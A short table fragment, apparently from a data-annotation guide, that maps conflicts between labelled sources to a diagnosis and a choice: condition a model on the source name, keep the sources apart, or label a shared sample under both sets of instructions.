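| Conflicts cluster where the instructions differ, and the source's name raises accuracy on both sources | Criteria difference | Condition on source |
| Conflicts cluster where the instructions differ, but only separate models reach full accuracy on both sources | Criteria difference that the shared model cannot learn | Keep apart |
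| The instructions differ, and the sources have few comparable pairs | Unknown | Keep apart until annotators have labelled a shared sample under both sets of instructions |
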